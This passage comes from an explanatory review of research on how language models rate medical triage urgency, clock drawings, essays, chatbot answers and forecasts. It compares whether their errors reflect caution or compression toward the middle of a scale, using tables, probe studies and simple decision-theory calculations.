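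The researchers then looked for the point at which the format takes effect. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that each respond to something fairly specific. Features that respond to medical content were active while a model read the case, whichever format followed. Just before the model produced its letter, those medical features were inactive, and most of the active features related to the answer instructions.

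The researchers used a second method to test whether the models still held information about urgency. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether D was an acceptable level for the case. While the models read the case, the probe ranked an emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time. At the end of the prompt, the rate fell to 87% for the smaller Gemma model, 84% for the larger one and 53% for Qwen, which is about chance.

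Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format affects the model when it selects an answer, not when it reads the case. Part of this result was inevitable because these models process text from left to right. They read the case before the instruction to choose a letter, so their activity up to that point must be the same in both formats. The probe's accuracy fell about as much in free text as with a letter, so the loss of urgency information can't by itself explain the difference between formats. When the researchers altered features linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. They treat the features as signs of what the model is processing rather than as causes of its answers.

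Even so, the probe results are hard to reconcile with the idea that these models miss emergencies only because they can't detect them. As the models processed the cases, their activations contained information about which ones were emergencies, at least in a form that a classifier could use.

### OpenAI's response and later models

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continuously updates the model, according to the medical news site Pulse Today. The second replication gives some support to the objection about typical use, since many free-text answers included requests for information that the original prompt didn't allow. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have handled the asthma patient correctly in a longer conversation, which neither study tested.

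In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. The Chinese version of the post, *提升 ChatGPT 的健康智能* (2026), says OpenAI measures progress with HealthBench and a professional version of it, using physician-written criteria, including appropriate escalation.

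*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is an outside test of ChatGPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, on breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health did worst. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases. Across all 150 responses, its advice was too mild 7 times and too urgent 8 times. The test used different cases and the general chatbot, so a newer ChatGPT Health might still tell the original asthma patient to wait a day or two.

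## Triage tests in which models err towards urgency

ChatGPT Health rated about half of the clear emergencies it was given as less urgent than they were. When 15 general-purpose chatbots triaged psychiatric cases on a very similar scale, they recognised nearly every emergency, and almost all their mistakes were recommendations to get help sooner than necessary.

### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

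*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, by Weilnhammer and colleagues, used 112 cases based on 28 pairings of a psychiatric problem with a danger, such as depression with a risk to dependent children. GPT-5.4 wrote one case for each pairing at each of four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Level A meant self-care or an appointment the patient already had, B an assessment within a week, C one within 24–48 hours, and D immediate emergency care. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the cases as long messages from the patient or someone close to them. The chatbots had to choose a level without asking questions.

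| Intended level | Correct answers | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 46.2% | +0.57 |
| B | 19.6% | +0.86 |
| C | 52.4% | +0.48 |
| D | 94.4% | −0.06 |

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The other 23 were all emergencies rated C, which is 5.5% of the 415 emergency trials (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9). Four chatbots got none of the B cases right.

Ratings hardly fell at D, so the pattern is caution rather than a pull toward the middle. The response slope, calculated from the average errors in the table, is about 0.77 because the chatbots raised their ratings at the lower levels but could not rate anything above D, the top of the scale. On its own, that slope would look like compression.

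Two of the 15 chatbots came closer to compression. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got 93% of the C cases right, but only 21% of the A cases and 79% of the emergencies. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored similarly, and the two account for 14 of the 23 missed emergencies. But both rated 86% of the B cases too high, so if they favoured any level, it was C rather than the middle of the scale.

In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbot described a serious decline or danger and still chose C, often because the patient wasn't suicidal or violent. Seven chatbots chose C for a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten and drunk too little for five days and couldn't stay safe alone. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake with asthma.

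Some of the apparent over-triage comes from the urgency levels the cases were written to have. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases, five to eight per case, and for 62 cases at least 75% of the raters agreed on a level. GPT-5.4 had written 11 of these as B, but the clinicians rated five of those as C. Scoring the chatbots against the clinicians' levels cut over-triage on the 62 cases from 36.1% to 23.1%, with emergency under-triage at 8.1%. Even then, 214 errors were toward urgency and 37 were away from it.

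The clinicians are also an imperfect standard. They spent less than two minutes on each case, and only one had psychiatry recorded as a specialty. Two clinicians agreed about a case 63.1% of the time on average, while a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58.2% of the time.

### Ordering cases and placing cut-offs

A chatbot may choose the wrong triage level because it can't tell which patients are worse off, or because it ranks patients correctly but calls too many of them urgent. To separate these two faults, Weilnhammer and colleagues first measured how well each chatbot ranked the cases, using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The chatbots ranked the cases about equally well, with scores from 0.785 to 0.867, although their accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.6%. The small differences in ranking had little to do with accuracy.

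The researchers also fitted cumulative-logit models, which in their usual form are

$$\ln\frac{P(R_j > k)}{P(R_j \le k)} = b_j x - c_{jk}$$

Here $R_j$ is the level that chatbot $j$ chooses, $x$ is the urgency of the case, and $b_j$ measures how strongly the chatbot's answers respond to urgency. The cut-off $c_{jk}$ is the point at which the chatbot moves from level $k$ to a higher one. Giving each chatbot its own cut-offs improved the fit greatly. Letting $b_j$ vary between chatbots as well made no clear difference to the fit (p = 0.59).

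The chatbots rated nearly half of the C cases as D, so their cut-off between the two levels was low. This fits a cautious rater, who sets every cut-off low, better than a central rater, who sets the one between C and D high. Relabelling each chatbot's answers afterwards, without changing their order of urgency, raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on reworded messages.

These cases are probably easier to rank by urgency than real patients, because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to make the facts of each case clearly justify its level.

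To check whether the triage prompt caused the lean toward urgency, the researchers ran a second test with no scale and no mention of triage. The chatbots wrote one sentence of advice instead of choosing a letter, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted the advice to a level. The chatbots still leaned toward urgency. Their advice was too urgent in 39.6% of trials and too mild in 1.4%, compared with 45.6% and 1.4% in the main test.

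The conversion may have added some urgency, because the judge's instructions were to score the most urgent action in each sentence. Two human coders agreed with the judge 81.6% of the time and with each other 82.6% of the time. But they used the same category definitions as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that the definitions were neutral.

The chatbots also rated their confidence, choosing "high" for 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Ratings that vary so little can't show whether the chatbots chose more urgent triage levels when they were in doubt.

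### Other kinds of cases

Researchers have tested models on many other medical cases, with different mixes of urgency. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave each of 22 ChatGPT models 45 descriptions of symptoms that people had posted online, repeating each description ten times. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six models in Chinese on 50 urological cases. The respiratory study *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 as well as ChatGPT-5.5.

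The table pools the models in each test.

| Test | True levels | Most urgent cases rated too low | Least urgent cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric | 28 cases at each of four levels | 5.5% | 54% |
| Self-triage | 2 emergency, 30 non-emergency, 13 self-care | 1% | 90% |
| Urology | 25 emergency, 14 outpatient, 11 home | 1% | About 25% |
| Respiratory | 50 high-, 50 moderate- and 50 low-risk | 15% | 10% (low and moderate risk combined) |

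The case mix makes the self-triage result ambiguous, because always choosing the middle level could also look like extreme caution. A program that answered "non-emergency", the middle level, every time would be right on 30 of the 45 cases, and 13 of its 15 errors (87%) would be too urgent.

Five models from 2023 behaved much like that program. The test cases were posts that Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) collected for *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Their five models correctly classified 95% of the non-emergencies, 6% of the self-care cases and half of the emergencies, and about 87% of their errors were too urgent. The later ChatGPT models recognised the emergencies in 435 of 440 trials, which fits caution better than a pull toward the middle, but all of those trials used the same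 two cases.

In urology, the models made few errors about who needed emergency care. They recommended less urgent care in 6 of 450 emergency trials and sent patients to the emergency department unnecessarily in 5 of the other 450. Most errors confused outpatient care with home observation. The models recommended home observation for 38 patients who needed an appointment, and an appointment for 49 who needed only home observation. Models that avoided the ends of the scale would rarely recommend home observation for patients who needed an appointment.

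One of the missed emergencies resembles ChatGPT Health's asthma case. A 58-year-old with diabetes had a slight fever, along with numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection. Claude Opus 4.8 advised a clinic visit "today or tomorrow", and going to the emergency department only if the fever rose, the swelling spread or the pain became severe.

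The respiratory study is evidence against the idea that models err only towards caution. Of the three models' first answers, 41 were too mild and 29 too urgent. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 of the 50 high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11, both more than ChatGPT-5.5. But two features of the study probably kept over-triage low. Some low-risk questions asked only for information or help with self-management, which gave the models less reason to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reviewers accepted more than one level of urgency for some questions.

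### Emergency-department records

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The comparison used the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, with gaps ranging from 0.15 levels for GPT-5 Instant to 0.74 for Grok.

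A model can rate patients as too urgent on average either because it is cautious or because it is pulled toward the middle. If a hospital has 10% of its patients at level 2, 30% at level 3 and 60% at level 4, a rater who puts everyone at level 3 would look half a level too urgent, because more patients belong at the less urgent level 4 than at level 2. Nedos and colleagues report each model's average lean toward or away from urgency but not its errors at each level, so their result fits either explanation.

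The models also predicted whether each patient needed admission to hospital. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the patients the physicians would admit, although its urgency ratings leaned slightly towards greater urgency. A model can therefore seem cautious on one question and not on another in the same answer.

*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 emergency records from a hospital database, mostly at levels 2 and 3, with few at level 4 and none at level 5. The older Claude models in the study did poorly on the most urgent patients but never confused them with the least urgent ones. Given symptoms and personal details, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct level for 62.2% of patients and one level too urgent for another 20.6%. Because level 1 was rare and level 5 absent, this set can show missed emergencies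 but provides little evidence about whether models pull mild cases toward the middle.

### Why one-way caution can be rational

Suppose that missing an emergency costs ten times as much as a needless emergency visit. If the probability of an emergency is $p$, sending the patient costs $1-p$ on average, because the visit is needless with that probability. Advising the patient to wait costs $10p$. Sending is cheaper when

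$$1-p < 10p \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

A patient with a 10% chance of an emergency should therefore go, although the visit will probably be unnecessary. If a miss is $r$ times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is $1/(r+1)$, which is 50% only when the two errors are equally bad.

The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 imaginary patients whose probabilities the model estimates correctly.

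| Chance of an emergency | Patients | Emergencies | Advice with a 9% threshold | Advice with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | Go now | Go now |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | Go now | Wait |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | Go now | Wait |
| 1% | 400 | 4 | Wait | Wait |

With the 9% threshold, the model misses 4 of the 164 emergencies but needlessly refers 440 of the other 836 patients, many with trivial complaints. Nearly all of its errors are too urgent, even though every probability is correct. With the 50% threshold, it makes 10 needless referrals but misses 74 emergencies. If each missed emergency counts as ten needless referrals, the errors are equivalent to 480 needless referrals with the lower threshold and 750 with the higher one.

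If each level too low is ten times as bad as each level too high, the best choice is the first level at which the probabilities, added up from A, reach about 91%. A patient with a 15% chance of being at A, 70% at B and 15% at C should therefore get C. In the psychiatric test, clinicians disagreed more about the cases written as B or C than about those written as A or D. If the chatbots were also less certain about the B and C cases, this kind of rule would help explain why they rated so many B cases too high.

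The psychiatric chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (rank correlation −0.73). We would expect this if the chatbots ranked cases by urgency about equally well but used different cut-offs. GPT-5.4 missed no emergencies but got only 25% of the C cases right. The trade-off isn't fixed, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of the emergencies right and also rated 93% of the A cases as A.

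Medical services accept a similar trade-off. Gaber and colleagues cite trauma care targets of at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. In the study by Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, about three-quarters of laypeople's errors on the Reddit cases were also too urgent. The researchers consider this sensible, because calling a family doctor does the patient no harm and failing to get treatment might, but they add that it can burden clinics.

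The right ratio depends on whose interests count. A developer that expects blame for a missed emergency, but not for a crowded waiting room, may want a more cautious model than a hospital would.

Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the chatbots' lean toward urgency may come from post-training designed to reduce risk, or from training data that contain many stories of worsening mental health. They couldn't test either idea because they had no versions of the chatbots from before preference training. If the first explanation is right, this training pushes ratings from C toward D, whereas a pull toward the middle would make D rarer.

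### How one model can look compressed and over-cautious

If a model tells two patients, one at C and one at D, to "see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if you get worse", its apparent error depends on the scoring method. Judges who ignore the conditional advice, like those who scored the free-text answers to the ChatGPT Health vignettes, would record C for both patients, and the model would seem to under-triage the emergency. Judges who score the most urgent action mentioned, as in the psychiatric control, could record D for both, and the model would then seem to over-triage the C patient.

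The wording of the scale also affects which advice counts as under-triage. The respiratory scale has a level for same-day care, just below emergency care, so advice to seek same-day care would count as under-triage for the D patient. The urology scale has no same-day level, and it counts advice to go to the emergency department "as soon as possible" as emergency advice.

More triage levels don't necessarily prevent missed emergencies. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) gave a model ten possible actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance, and the model still under-triaged patients with warning signs.

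The results can also depend on which cases are used. The five models in the 2023 test recognised 19% of self-care cases in an older set written by clinicians but only 6% in the set of Reddit posts.

Changing the prompt can move the cut-offs without retraining. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested ten ChatGPT models on the Reddit posts. With a plain request to classify each case, the models correctly identified 13.4% of the self-care cases. The share rose to 29.8% with a prompt to compare the patient with typical cases and imagine carrying out the usual decision. Accuracy on the emergencies and non-emergencies remained high. Some models that had rarely or never recommended self-care began to do so with the second prompt, so how they approached the task explains at least part of why they seldom used the lowest level.

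Results don't change steadily in one direction with newer models. In the ChatGPT comparison by Kopka and colleagues, the share of errors that were too urgent fell from 100% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 69% for o4-mini-high, then rose to 99% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. In the psychiatric test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 50% of the A cases right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 93%.

Different products can also give different results on the same cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test of OpenEvidence, another medical AI system, on the vignettes used to test ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, far fewer than ChatGPT Health, and missed none when the vignettes included clinical findings.

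## Models scoring clock drawings, essays and other answers

In triage, caution can hide a pull toward the middle or look like one, because missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit. This imbalance is smaller when models score drawings and essays, and researchers have far more human scores to compare with the models'.

### 597 clock drawings

In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician checks the drawing for signs of cognitive impairment. Zhang and colleagues used a scale from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Their balanced set of 597 drawings came from a US survey of people aged 65 and over. Four language models received each drawing with a few words describing each score, and returned only a number. For comparison, the researchers trained image classifiers on other drawings from the survey.

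The last two columns of the table use the study's screening rule, which counts scores of 0 to 3 as impaired and 4 or 5 as intact.

| Rater | Average error | Within one level | Impaired drawings recognised | Intact drawings recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
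| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 matches the best classifier when a miss of one level counts as agreement. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a true score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a true score of 5. All 117 errors count as agreement under that measure, and they add only 0.20 to the average error. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

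Zhang and colleagues worry that errors at the extremes do the most harm in screening. But under their own rule, scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 doesn't change the result, because a 1 still counts as impaired and a 4 as intact. Larger errors, or errors nearer the cut-off, do change it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72% of the intact drawings at 3 or below, so it was marking harshly as well as avoiding 5s. Caution could also explain these low scores, since a low score in this test sends someone for further checks, but it wouldn't explain why true 0s became 1s.

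### Why GPT-5 missed the two ends

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26% of the clock drawings whose true score was 4 and 22% of those whose true score was 5, so it apparently couldn't tell the two apart. The prompt offered little help, since it described a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction of the clock task". Zhang and colleagues take the 5s given to true 4s as proof that GPT-5 could use the top score, and that its reluctance to give true 5s a 5 was a scoring habit, not a failure of perception. But a rater who saw the difference and disliked giving 5s would still give more of them to the better drawings.

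At the bottom of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings whose true score was 0 and to 2 of the 100 whose true score was 1. It could distinguish the two groups to some extent but still gave too few 0s. That fits an aversion to extreme scores. It also fits a literal reading of "not recognizable as a clock", since GPT-5 already had the information that each drawing was meant to be one.

The researchers tried adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score. They also tried removing the clinical terms, in case medical language was making the model cautious.

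| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error | True 0s scored 0 | True 5s scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled accuracy at the top without retraining but barely improved it at the bottom. Much of the problem at the top was probably that GPT-5 didn't know where the human scorers set the cutoff.

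Removing the clinical terms made the scores worse, which is evidence against medical wording as the cause of the compression. But the new prompt also told the model to act as an expert in image quality instead of neuropsychology. Such an expert might well mark down a shaky pencil drawing that a neuropsychologist would accept, so the fall from 22% to 5% may reflect a change in what the model was judging.

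### What the classifiers can and can't show

Zhang and colleagues also compared response slopes, which they call calibration slopes, by plotting each rater's average score against the true score. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the best classifier's (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096), a difference of about a quarter of a point over the whole scale from 0 to 5. GPT-5 made errors toward the centre on 34.0% of the drawings. The classifier, which never went through preference training, made them on 25.6%, about three-quarters as often.

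The remaining gap could also have causes other than preference training. The classifiers learned from tens of thousands of drawings with human scores, so they could copy how these scorers used the scale, including how often they gave a 0 or a 5. The language models had only the short descriptions. The two kinds of system also differ in design, size and training images. Any of these differences could give the classifiers a wider spread of scores.

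The researchers doubt that a shortage of extreme cases in the training data fully explains the compression, partly because it appeared on a balanced test. But balancing the test doesn't change what the models had already learned, so a tendency toward middle scores learned from unbalanced data would remain.

### Essay raters 219 points apart

Sunkavalli pre-registered an essay-scoring audit, fixing its hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They scored each essay three times, from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English school essays.

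The models differed most in severity. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 below it, with the other ten models in between. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but correlation doesn't measure severity. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

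Severity also changed when a developer released a new version.

| Change of model | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If preference training taught models one particular way of using a scale, successive versions would be unlikely to move this far in opposite directions. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through a single hosting service, so changes in that service's software may have caused part of the shifts.

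On the Portuguese essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Across all the essays, the average model scored 88 points too low. Without that overall harshness, the weakest fifth would be 150 points too high and the strongest fifth 128 points too low, so scores would be pulled toward the middle fairly evenly from both ends. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper limits because errors in the human scores inflate them. This part of the audit was exploratory, not pre-registered.

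On the English essays, where a second human rater's scores remove this inflation, all 11 models still compressed their scores on two of the four essay sets. They showed no compression on another set, and on a set of long narratives the typical model scored weak essays more harshly and strong ones more generously. If training had made these models averse to extreme scores, that aversion shouldn't disappear or reverse when the essay task changes.

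### Narrow scores that are still too wide

Some compression occurs because the prompt gives little detail about the scale. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five open-weight assistants score nearly 40,000 essays. A short prompt gave only the scale and the names of the traits, while a long one included the full scoring guide. The table shows the results of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, for overall quality (1 to 6) and for grammar in essays by English learners (1 to 5).

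| | Human spread | Model spread, short prompt | Model spread, full guide | Average error, short prompt | Average error, full guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.91 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| Grammar | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.37 | −1.04 | −0.95 |

Spread here is the standard deviation. For overall quality, the full guide removed most of the compression and nearly all the harshness. For grammar, the guide made the compression worse, and the model marked about a point too low with either prompt. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model penalizes formal mistakes that human raters forgive when the meaning is clear. They didn't investigate whether alignment training or the training data caused the harshness.

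A narrow spread is also what a calibrated judge with limited information produces, so the calibration slope is more informative. The published figures are enough to work it out. Kucia and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which equals

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(R) + b^2}$$

where $T$ is the human score, $R$ is the model's score and $b$ is the average error. For overall quality with the full guide, kappa is 0.601, so

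$$\mathrm{Cov}(T,R) \approx \frac{0.601 \times (1.01^2 + 0.91^2 + 0.05^2)}{2} \approx 0.556$$

Dividing by the variance of the model's scores, $0.91^2$, gives a calibration slope of about 0.67. The slope is about 0.87 with the short prompt. The same calculation gives slopes between about 0.5 and 0.9 for all ten traits in the study under both prompts.

A slope above 1 would mean that a model's scores sit closer to the middle than its accuracy justifies. Every slope is below 1, so although the models' scores vary less than the human scores, they still vary more than their accuracy justifies. Random error in the human scores doesn't bias the slope. The results are approximate because the inputs are averages over two parts of each dataset. The slope also summarizes all the scores together, so it might not reveal a model that avoided only the very lowest and highest marks.

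*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports much stronger compression. On a six-point scale, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. The median model matched the human score on only 3% of the essays that humans scored 5 or 6.

Even this may be close to what uncertainty alone would produce. The average score rises by 1.85 over five levels, a response slope of about 0.37, and the median model's spread is 0.62 times the human spread. Dividing the response slope by the square of 0.62 gives a calibration slope of about 0.96. This estimate is crude because it uses only the two end groups and mixes an average over models with a figure for the median model. Still, it is far below the 1.67 for the judges in the earlier example who shrank their ratings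 without good reason.

Essay length helps explain why the models track human scores so loosely. Length correlated at 0.73 with human scores but at 0.42 with the median model's. It still correlated at 0.64 with human scores after the researchers controlled for the median model's score. If human raters give their top marks mostly to long essays and a model gives length less weight, the model will give many of those essays ordinary marks, and its average for the top group will fall toward the middle. Kucia and colleagues found a similar difference on their overall-quality essays, with correlations of 0.71 for humans and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B.

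### Scores that bunch at the generous end

Developers often use language models to grade chatbot answers, and the scores tend to be too high. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Twelve models rated every answer on a ten-point scale without seeing the other answer or a reference answer. The chosen answers usually scored above 8. Two of the stronger graders, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

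This bunching makes answers hard to tell apart. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. A ten-point scale reduced that to 27%, so some of the ties came from having too few levels. A rejected answer can still be good, so a high score for one isn't necessarily a mistake.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared model scores with human scores for nearly 4,800 answers on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that model graders compress their scores toward the centre, but DeepSeek-V3's many 5s don't fit that pattern. The preference for 4 is more ambiguous, because Girrbach and colleagues list average human scores of 3.5 and 3.8 for the two datasets, and a grader leaning toward the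 typical human score would also give many 4s.

Small changes to the prompt also moved the scores, so the part of the scale a model uses most often depends partly on the prompt. When Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5, 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores changed. Adding a sample answer with a score between 1 and 4 moved the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models toward the sample's score.

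### Guessing how baseball fans rated a game

In another kind of rating task, a model predicts a score that someone has already given. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) used about 10,000 surveys from fans of five US baseball teams. Each fan had rated a game from 0 to 10 and written comments, and GPT models predicted the rating from the comments alone. The researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the predictions.

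All four combinations of prompt and model guessed too low, by 0.83 to 1.18 points on average. The table shows the best one.

| Fan's rating | Exact guesses | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 12% | 2.05 |
| 8 | 30% | 1.66 |
| 10 | 68% | 0.42 |

This model was most accurate for fans who gave a 10, where its guesses averaged 9.58. A rater who avoided extremes would do badly at 10 and well around 5 or 6. For fans who gave ratings from 5 to 8, the model mostly guessed too low, so many of its errors were toward the bottom of the scale rather than the middle. Only the lowest ratings look compressed, since its guesses averaged 2 for fans who gave a 0.

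The fans' ratings averaged about 7.7, so a lean toward the typical rating would have raised the doubtful guesses. Those guesses were too low because many fans complained about one thing but still enjoyed the day. One fan described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor, then rated the experience 8, but the model guessed 4. Hong and colleagues argue that the comments don't show how much a complaint mattered to the fan, and that models also give negative details too much weight. Telling the model to look for an overall verdict and not to over-penalise minor complaints reduced the average shortfall from 0.96 to 0.83.

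### Essay scores from base models

The scoring tests above used finished assistants or models that developers had trained as graders. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) instead used 25 base models with 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters. The models scored 75 pieces of writing from an English test for college students in Taiwan.

Huang and colleagues studied whether a model handles grammar, vocabulary and other criteria separately, so their results can't show whether base models avoid extreme scores. They report a median correlation of 0.41 between the models' scores and human scores, but not how widely the models' scores spread or how often the models used the top and bottom marks. They also didn't test the assistants built from the same base models.

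One of their results bears on the causes of compression. They trained a simple predictor to estimate the human score from a model's internal activity. For the longest writing task, the predictor explained an average of 77% of the variance in human scores at the layer where it worked best in each model. Its performance usually weakened toward the final layer, with a median drop of 34% across models and tasks. These estimates are rough because each task had only 21 to 30 pieces of writing. But they suggest that information about quality can be lost before a model produces its answer, even without preference training. The loss of urgency information that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found in the Gemma and Qwen assistants may have the same cause.

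Huang and colleagues calculated each base model's score by averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Running the same calculation on the chat versions of these models would show whether their scores move toward the middle after post-training.

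## Forecast probabilities that sit too close to 50 per cent

Researchers can check a forecast against what happened, whereas they can check an essay score only against other people's scores. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance will happen. If 80% of those events happen, and only 20% of the events it gives a 30% chance, the model's forecasts are too close to 50%.

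The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-o)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

No forecaster can avoid the first term. The second is the penalty for forecasting a probability other than $p$. For example, forecasting 80% when the true chance is 95% adds 0.0225. Forecasters therefore can't improve their expected Brier score by hedging, whereas a squared penalty on triage levels can make a middle level the best answer for a probable emergency.

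### The claim about safety training

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around GPT-4 that searched for news and then forecast yes-or-no events. On 914 test questions from five forecasting platforms, its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the platforms' human crowds (lower is better). On a separate set of questions, it beat the crowd when the crowd was unsure and lost when the crowd was nearly certain, probably because it rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues hypothesised that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

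The supporting figures come from questions on which the crowd was within five points of 0 or 100%. The system's accuracy there was 7% higher, but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. A forecast of 20% for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.04, while a forecast of 2% gets almost zero, so the worse Brier score fits hedging. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't make clear what the system's accuracy was compared with. It can hardly be the crowd's accuracy, since a well-calibrated crowd that is 95% sure is right about 95% of the time, which leaves no room for a 7% improvement. If it is the system's own accuracy on other questions, the figure shows only that near-certain questions are easier.

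The system may also have lacked information. Its scores improved more slowly than the crowd's as the closing date approached. Halawi and colleagues attribute this to hedging even when the evidence was decisive, but a system should also stay unsure if its search misses the decisive article.

The system was well calibrated. Most of the remaining error was underconfidence near 0 and 100%, and standard recalibration methods didn't improve its score, so there can't have been much compression to remove. The researchers also built in some moderation. They fine-tuned one of the two models on forecasts that had beaten the crowd's, but to prevent overconfidence they discarded any that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 points and averaged each of the rest with the crowd's forecast. The system's final answer was a trimmed mean of six forecasts.

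Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, suggested that RLHF might draw GPT-4's forecasts toward 50%, and tested this by entering GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the crowd scored 0.07, where lower is better. GPT-4's forecasts were somewhat closer to 50% than the crowd's, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.47), and Schoenegger and Park concluded that their data didn't support the hypothesis. With 23 questions, they could have detected only a large difference. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown a bias, because a forecaster who knows less than the crowd should stay closer to 50%.

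### Stretching forecasts away from 50%

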